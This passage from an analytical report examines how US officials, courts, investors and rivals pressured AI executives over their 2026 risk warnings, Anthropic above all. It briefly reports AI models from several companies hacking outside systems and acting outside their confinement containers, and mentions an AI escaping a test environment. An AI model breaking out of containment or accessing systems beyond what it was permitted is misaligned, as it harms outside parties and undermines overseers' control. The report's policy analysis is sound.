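Democrats had made a similar complaint in the summer. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, sent Amodei questions about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Amodei replied two weeks later. On 2 September Casar's office called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the container meant to confine it.

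This criticism is fair. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier lab and says the public deserves to know about the dangers, so people can reasonably check how quickly his own company reports its failures. Companies normally finish an internal review first, but someone whose website had been affected would probably have preferred to hear sooner.

### The case against the warnings

The regulatory-capture argument is stronger than its proponents sometimes make it sound. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* centers on Amodei's statement, in a June 2026 essay, that the most powerful AI may one day look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" than like cars or airplanes. If the government agreed, it would license a few companies to handle such AI and forbid everyone else from doing so. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be impossible because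 nobody can recall a file once it has been widely copied. Anthropic would almost certainly get a license, while its smaller competitors would not.

This argument holds even if Amodei believes his warnings, because he could still end up with a government-protected market. His sincerity might even make matters worse, because someone who was overstating the danger on purpose would know when to stop. If Congress passed strict rules because of a danger that turned out to be exaggerated, the public would face higher prices and slower progress, and the companies that had raised the alarm would collect much of the gain.

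Wimbish and Dayen (2026), critics on the left, suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic might want to slow down because they were spending money so quickly. They thought Democrats who were panicking about the end of the world could just use existing laws.

Executives' warnings also affect the public. Most Americans already told pollsters that AI was bad for society, and a warning of extinction gives ordinary people nothing to do except worry. Curi wrote that such talk turns a complicated regulatory debate into an "impossible moral panic". Lawmakers who have to decide about electricity bills, children's chatbots and state laws can reasonably resent a chief executive who keeps bringing up human extinction.

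Moreno identified a real tension. It is strange for Amodei to sell the product if he thinks there is a 25% chance of disaster, and he should not claim there is such a chance if he doesn't believe it.

### How well the case holds up

Amodei usually answers the last point by saying that other companies would build the technology anyway, perhaps less carefully. People who think the race itself is the danger will not be satisfied by this. But Moreno's remedy would be worse. American law requires a company selling shares to tell buyers about the important risks. A founder who believed there was a 25% chance of disaster but talked only about national security would be keeping that belief from the savers Moreno wanted to protect.

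The critics probably overstate how much executives' warnings contribute to public fear. Clark described a schoolteacher in his wife's family who had dreamed a few years earlier of being stuck behind a robot car that nobody could move. People were also worried about their jobs and about data centers being built nearby, and would have been even if Amodei had kept quiet.

Anthropic's lobbying offers mixed evidence for the capture argument. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. SB 53, the state law that Anthropic supported that year, puts its main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spares startups, so it would be the wrong bill for a company that wanted to crush small competitors.

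The argument looks stronger on open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict these models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models that compete with them, was the most prominent company that did not sign. But declining to sign is not the same as seeking a ban, and Amodei said he had "never advocated" one, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

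Another episode is awkward for both sides. On 5 October, the day of Moreno's letter, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the administration about its testing rules for frontier models. According to 李's summary of their account, which relied on press reports, a White House office drafted a plan in May to require a 60-day government evaluation and let the government block dangerous models, but the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

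If the account is accurate, Anthropic resisted the kind of government gatekeeping that critics say it wants. This counts against the theory that the company wants licenses to keep competitors out, but supports a different criticism, that it warns of catastrophe and then objects when someone proposes a binding rule. Anthropic may have had good reasons to dislike that particular draft. By September its policy chief was calling for a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

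In October Anthropic proposed an AI safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws. The company had broadly opposed overriding them unless strong federal rules took their place. The bill also defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. That definition caused an outcry, although California's law already used a similar threshold. One of the company's senior policy staff then walked back parts of the bill. Curi reported that the episode made Washington trust Anthropic less. The loss of trust is understandable, but a company following a sophisticated strategy would presumably have handled the bill better.

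### Why Amodei?

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had also backed a slowdown, but the adviser's memo and Moreno's letter were about Amodei, partly because he wrote the essay and the others endorsed it. Curi and Caputo found that people around Trump regarded Amodei as the chief spokesperson for AI safety, and as an easy foil because of his politics.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Musk spent more than $250 million that year to help elect Trump, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife later gave $25 million to Trump's main political fund. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. This record would make Anthropic the easiest of these companies for a Trump adviser to attack in a midterm campaign. Curi and Caputo wrote that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic had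 hired too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians".

Disputes over state AI laws probably mattered at least as much as the warnings. Sacks was already attacking Anthropic over these laws in October 2025, eleven months before anyone at the company asked for a slowdown. Trump's allies wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, and Anthropic opposed this more openly than any other leading lab. The two sides had also fallen out over government business earlier in 2026. These earlier disputes make it difficult to say how much of the hostility was a reaction to the warnings.

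The memo had been circulating for two weeks when Anthropic told officials about the government websites, so the late disclosure cannot explain why Trump's allies singled out Amodei. It did give people who already disliked the company a better reason to dislike it.

Party loyalty does not fully explain these positions. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". Wallstreetcn reported in September that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, supported a slowdown. Sanders also supported one. He reminded Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of their companies' earlier promises and told them to "stand by your words" and pause. If they did not act, he wrote, he and his Senate colleagues would. An executive who stopped talking about the risks to please Moreno would therefore face more criticism from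 Sanders.

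## Has the US government punished companies whose leaders warn?

Politicians' insults have done Anthropic little measurable harm, but in 2026 the US government also took three measures with legal force against the company. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its newest models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, demanded documents and testimony. Only the FTC's demands came after the September 2026 slowdown call, and they also went to OpenAI.

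Any of these measures could be a punishment for what Anthropic's leaders had said. They could also be about something else, such as a contract or a security flaw. Or officials may have believed the warnings and acted on them.

### What the First Amendment forbids

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the test for retaliation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the officials' response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Officials can still win if they prove that they would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that they could have.

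The test asks how an ordinary speaker would react, so Amodei does not lose a case by being hard to intimidate.

Contractors get somewhat weaker protection. When the government acts as a customer or employer, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. They call this the *Pickering* test, after a 1968 case about a schoolteacher.

Officials can also break the law with a threat alone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not punish anyone, but it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and said that the police had the lists too. A police officer usually visited soon afterward. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors were officially free to ignore the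 letters. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the case about New York's insurance regulator, the justices drew on *Bantam Books* to distinguish lawful persuasion from coercion.

### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

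In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin later described the private negotiations as respectful.

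They were also arguing in public. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with realism, and ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Later that month Amodei published the essay in which he warned of casualties in the millions and also called for hard limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies.

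Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply the model without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

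### The designation

The next afternoon Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if they did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

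On 3 March Hegseth signed the supply-chain-risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier is a security risk, and it restricts official use of the supplier's products. He relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, separately lets officials exclude risky technology suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions under the earlier version of Section 3252 described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

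Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A court order prevented most of these losses.

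### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Lin heard the challenge to the Section 3252 designation and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the Section 4713 designation.

On 26 March Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and she called what it had done instead "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (both quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation.

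Lin relied heavily on officials' own words and actions. Hegseth and Trump had mentioned the company's rhetoric and politics while announcing the penalties, and Michael had listed its behavior in the press as a reason for distrust. No one had called the two limits a security risk in the two years they had been in force. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's view that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

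The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution, because it was his job to balance the risks of new technology. On free speech, the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to anything it had said (Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)).

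The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin ruled on a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, both announced in angry posts. The D.C. Circuit ruled on one formal decision about what the military buys, which a contract dispute can explain much more easily than it can the ban and boycott. But the judges did disagree about why officials acted as they did during the same few weeks.

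Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. For now, the Section 4713 designation stands. It restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's ruling blocks the other measures. The government had appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

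### Was the Pentagon punishing warnings?

If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI safety. But the speech that most annoyed the Pentagon concerned surveillance and weapons. Neither Hegseth nor Trump mentioned human extinction or an AI takeover when announcing the measures. Amodei's January essay, which is in the file the Pentagon gave the court, covered both kinds of danger, but Lin discussed only what he wrote about surveillance and weapons.

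Hegseth's ultimatum supports the contract explanation, because he demanded that Amodei accept a clause, not that he stop writing essays. Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing. Lin disagreed, because government lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract allowed. That argument may reflect the lawyers' strategy more than what Hegseth would have done in February. OpenAI's case also supports the contract explanation. Altman has warned about AI catastrophe for years, yet his company announced a Pentagon deal hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic.

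The case is harder because a refusal can itself express an opinion. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes punishing a company for its views from punishing it for refusing to take part in something it considers wrong, a refusal the First Amendment does not automatically protect. The post nevertheless treats officials' complaints about a "WOKE COMPANY" and its "corporate virtue-signaling" as near-admissions that Anthropic's opinions were part of what bothered them.

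The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude or why Hegseth told contractors to stop buying it for work unrelated to the military. Most likely, Anthropic's refusal started the dispute and its public criticism made the response much broader. Other labs had reason to worry even if their own warnings were about something else. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies said the measures threatened to chill professional debate about the technology, including its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

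Pentagon officials may also have believed part of what AI labs say about their own products. Michael wrote that AI models were easy to manipulate and might contain hidden biases. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Jack Clark had described AI similarly in his talk about the mysterious creature in the bedroom, but he was arguing for caution with every lab's models. In court, the government used the same property as a reason to distrust his company in particular.

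### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter restricting two newly launched Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic needed a license to export them or to give any foreign person access, even one working for the company in the United States. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export".

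Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a license without first writing a rule for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described applying such controls to AI models, and to accessing them, as unprecedented. Companies have little recourse because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law normally used to challenge agencies.

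Anthropic cut off access for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos to selected organizations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means technology reaching people who should not have it. Customers began to regain access the next day, and the government has not reimposed the controls.

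There are reasons to suspect punishment. The letter applied to one company, which was suing the government at the time and had published a report on self-improving AI eight days earlier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration, which suggests a conflict more than a licensing question.

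The evidence for a real security concern is stronger. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's most important business partners, had identified a cybersecurity risk in the models. Anthropic added new safeguards, and the controls ended. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" and said it had committed to working on standards for security tests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The earlier feud may explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but so may the fact that its models were already on sale.

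Officials had also heard about the danger from Anthropic itself. In April the company announced that it would deploy an earlier Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use the model. An official who attended such a briefing could have been alarmed by a reported flaw in the successor without holding a grudge against the company.

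So this episode is at least as consistent with officials believing the warnings as with officials resenting them. It also resembles what Anthropic later asked for, a government power to block unsafe models. But a law could set out tests in advance and apply them to every developer, whereas Anthropic received a letter that other companies couldn't read to learn how to avoid the same treatment.

### The FTC's questions

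The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, and in early October a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. According to a person familiar with the inquiry cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials.

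On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), people at other AI companies had also received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and it had not accused either company of breaking the law when it sent them.

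The agency's authority comes from its long-standing power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

There is little evidence that the FTC was punishing the companies for what their leaders said. It had an ordinary reason to investigate, because AI agents from both companies had broken into other people's computer systems that year. Anthropic told officials about the government websites less than a week before the FTC sent its document demands, though the investigation was already under way. The agency sent OpenAI the same kind of demand as Anthropic, even though OpenAI and its president had much better relations with Trump. But Altman and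 Amodei had both called for a slowdown, so the FTC could still have been hostile to that call. Comparing their treatment with that of a lab that had similar incidents but kept quiet about the risks would be more informative.

The demand for testimony came at a bad time for Anthropic, but the timing is weak evidence of punishment, because a company preparing a share sale that large has something important scheduled almost every week.

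The FTC may simply have believed the companies' warnings. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* linked the subpoenas to growing public concern about frontier AI, which the two companies' leaders had done much to raise. If a chief executive warns of disaster as openly as Amodei does, a consumer-protection agency can reasonably ask what he tells his customers.

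### Why being believed can discourage candor

Executives may say less about risks even if they don't feel persecuted. Suppose a lab tells the government that its newest model can break into hospital networks, and the government blocks the lab's foreign sales the following week. That may be the right decision, but the lab's lawyers will still want to review the next report before it goes out, and they will probably want it to disclose less.

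Investigations create the same incentive. If a company publishes a detailed account of an incident, the FTC knows which documents to ask for. A company that discloses a danger is harder to accuse of deception, but the disclosure also helps show that harm was likely and that its managers knew. Lawyers could therefore argue for more openness or less, but in practice they tend to prefer less.

These pressures discourage specific warnings more than general ones. If an executive says that a particular model escaped from its test environment on a particular day, a regulator has a product and a date to act on. A statement that AI might destroy humanity provides neither. Officials who take warnings seriously could therefore hear a lot about the risk to humanity and little about recent failures, which would be more useful for them to know about.

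The pressure also favors companies that run few safety tests, because they have little to report, at least until something goes wrong in public.

Officials need not leave a dangerous product on the market just because its maker was honest about the danger. Aviation offers a compromise. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it promptly, but not if it involved serious misconduct.

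### Where the law does not help

Lin's ruling gave Anthropic limited protection because it left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier lawfully. A contractor can sue if officials drop it because of its opinions, but it has to prove that this was their motive, and officials nearly always have other reasons. For example, a purchasing officer who prefers a vendor that causes no trouble can write that the competitor was cheaper, and that may well be true.

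Access to officials is even harder to protect in court. No one has a constitutional right to meet the president, and the aides who advised against a meeting with Amodei did not need a legal basis. A lab that loses its informal contacts may hear about a new rule weeks after its competitors do, but it would have trouble showing a court what it had lost.

Judges also defer to the government on national security. The D.C. Circuit did so in wartime, and Congress has given export decisions additional protection. An agency investigating a real incident has a valid reason to send a subpoena, even if some of its officials are glad to send it.

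Anthropic had unusually good evidence in court because Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties online and insulted the company in the same posts. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticizes officials both for flimsy security claims and for publicly berating a business. Future officials could respond by having better reasons for penalties, or by staying off social media. A company would find it much harder to win in court against an official who said nothing publicly and signed a routine procurement memo.

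After the February measures, Amodei had good reason to read Trump's "hoax" posts of September as more than an opinion. Eighteen days before the posts, a federal judge had found that the president and his defense secretary had punished Amodei's company for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit, which later reached a different conclusion, had not yet ruled.

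## What pressure comes from investors, rivals and the stock market?

The First Amendment restricts government officials but not investors or rivals. A venture capitalist can legally refuse to back a company because he dislikes its chief executive's opinions, and a competitor can ridicule those opinions in public. But some of these people also advise the president or fund the campaigns of lawmakers who would have to act on a warning, so their objections can have political influence.

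### Investors and SB 1047

The investors' main accusation is that AI executives want regulation to protect them from competition. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made it before most politicians did. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers supported because they profited from selling it illegally. He wrote that the AI bootleggers were chief executives who wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that startups and open-source software could not threaten. He was also suspicious of the Baptists, and wrote that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers."

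A year later Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied against California's SB 1047, arguing that the bill would hurt startups and people who publish open models. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech", meaning startups.

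The objection about open models was reasonable, and legislators partly addressed it by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The objection about startups was weaker because hardly any startup could spend $100 million on training one model.

The labs' positions don't fit the bootlegger theory very well either. OpenAI opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes before concluding that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

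Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump before the 2024 election, partly because of his approach to technology. After the election, Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at their firm, became a White House adviser on AI alongside David Sacks, also an investor. In October 2025, while in office, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, repeating what investors had been saying for two years. Sacks has also co-hosted the *All-In* podcast with Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of seeking power for Anthropic. The podcast runs the conference where Trump phoned Jensen Huang on stage.

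Three weeks after the September 2026 slowdown call, other investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. Amodei's warnings clearly hadn't cut him off from capital, though nobody can know what the valuation would have been if he had kept quiet.

### Huang, Nadella and the backlash

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, criticized Amodei by name well before Trump did. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says," and accused Amodei of believing that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei later called that accusation an outrageous lie.

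In January 2026 Huang said on the *No Priors* podcast that constant talk about the end of the world was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that companies asking governments for more regulation had conflicting motives.

Safety work costs money, and an industry that scares off investors will have less to spend. But little of the money that the warnings might deter would have gone to safety. Most of it would have bought chips, many of them from Nvidia. Amodei also wants the US government to keep the best of those chips out of China, so he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would be at odds even if they agreed about the risk of extinction.

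Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is milder. He said at Davos in January 2026 that the industry would lose the public's permission to use scarce energy unless AI improved things like health and education. Curi and Caputo name him and Huang among the chief executives trying to win over the public with a more positive message as a populist backlash against AI grows. On this view, a warning from one company harms all the others. For example, if Amodei persuades a town that AI might kill everyone, Microsoft may have more trouble building a data center there.

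Both companies are also investors in Anthropic. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Neither chief executive is known to have used this relationship to quiet Amodei, but he has reason to care about their complaints because their companies are both suppliers to Anthropic and shareholders in it.

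### An argument at the White House

Huang also has influence in Washington. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos had also courted Trump, but that experts thought Huang's opinion counted for more. Trump said during the call to the *All-In* stage that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world."

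Two weeks after that call, on 29 September, Huang and other executives confronted Amodei at the White House about his public warnings. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey of the Wall Street Journal first reported the meeting, citing people familiar with the matter, and *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) summarized their story.

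凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's story, adds that about two dozen chief executives had eaten lunch in the East Room before a smaller group went to the Roosevelt Room to finish the principles with White House aides and advisers. There, Amodei's peers asked him why he spoke in such extreme terms in public. Some sources recalled him saying that companies should tell the public truthfully what their models can do and not play down the risks.

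Zuckerberg had drafted the principles, and Huang had helped win the labs' support for them. When Amodei raised safety concerns over lunch, Zuckerberg answered that the best way to address them was for the whole industry to implement the principles. According to 凤凰网, Zuckerberg also talked often with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department oversees an important AI testing office. Lutnick had signed the June order restricting Anthropic's models.

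Competitors asked the executive why he kept alarming their customers, and they asked in front of the president's staff, while everyone was settling rules that the government would accept in place of a law. No one reported a threat, and competitors are entitled to ask such a question, but the setting made it more than ordinary commercial pressure. An executive in that position could easily conclude that his rivals and the administration wanted the same thing from him.

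But Amodei had met Trump for lunch at the White House two days earlier, their first face-to-face talks, and Trump praised him to reporters afterward.

### Election money

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS, which listed Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the main donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet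 lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against strict rules, while its chief executive endorsed a slowdown.

The network was one of several that copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described Fairshake's method as building up a huge fund to punish candidates who want regulation and support friendly ones in both parties. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argued that lawmakers did what the crypto committees wanted largely because they thought the committees could defeat them.

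The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Leading the Future's Republican arm was running advertisements in Texas that never mentioned AI. A lawmaker who repeats an executive's warning could therefore lose an election because of a few million dollars' worth of advertising about other subjects.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition, Sledge reported, that the money not go toward elections, though a gift for one purpose frees other funds. The safety side spent more early on. In June, Fortune (2026) put its spending at nearly $28 million, against $22 million for the other camp.

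The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

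Both networks then became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In all, the AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

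Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most Republicans backed by either camp lost as Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centers. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Lawmakers who watched these races have less reason to fear the industry's money than in the spring, and so less reason to avoid repeating its executives' warnings.

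The campaign also partly supported Huang's complaint. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and systems that "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The public had heard the warning that AI might kill everyone from the companies themselves.

### What a company may say before it sells shares

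When a company lists on the stock market, US publicity rules give its executives reasons to say less before the shares are sold, but disclosure rules require them to describe dangers they might prefer to leave out.

A company generally may not offer its shares to the public until it has publicly filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that raises investors' interest in the shares. After the filing, executives can pitch the shares in person, but most written offers have to take the form of a prospectus. If a company breaks these rules, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Salesforce postponed its listing after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, cooperated with a New York Times profile. That same year, Google had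 to add the text of its founders' *Playboy* interview to its prospectus.

The exceptions include routine factual information about the business and, under Rule 135, a bare notice that a sale is coming. Anthropic used Rule 135 in June 2026 to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The notice is a few sentences long, gives no price or number of shares, and includes the standard line that it "is not an offer to sell securities".

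These rules are meant to stop hype. Although a prediction of disaster doesn't look much like hype, Amodei's warnings usually come with striking claims about how capable Anthropic's models are, which would worry a cautious lawyer. He published the slowdown essay when the restrictions were at their tightest, between the June notice and the public filing in October. So the rules did not keep a determined chief executive quiet, though they probably gave his lawyers a reason to review his drafts.

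### Anthropic's prospectus

In the prospectus itself, however, a company must describe the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the document misstates or omits something material, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. Established public companies have some legal protection for honest forecasts, but it does not cover a first share sale. Lawyers therefore have good reason to write that something could happen without guessing when.

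Commentators wondered in September how the lawyers would handle the risk of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possibility of ending civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". The State of AI, a small website, suggested that playing the danger down might be riskier for Anthropic than admitting it, because Evan Hubinger had already published his own estimate of the chance of extinction. The site still expected the lawyers to describe the danger in more familiar terms.

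Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. SpaceX, whose founder Elon Musk has also warned about AI for years, had 38 pages of risk factors. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people "within our organization" shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

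Other passages are more specific. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported these disclosures:

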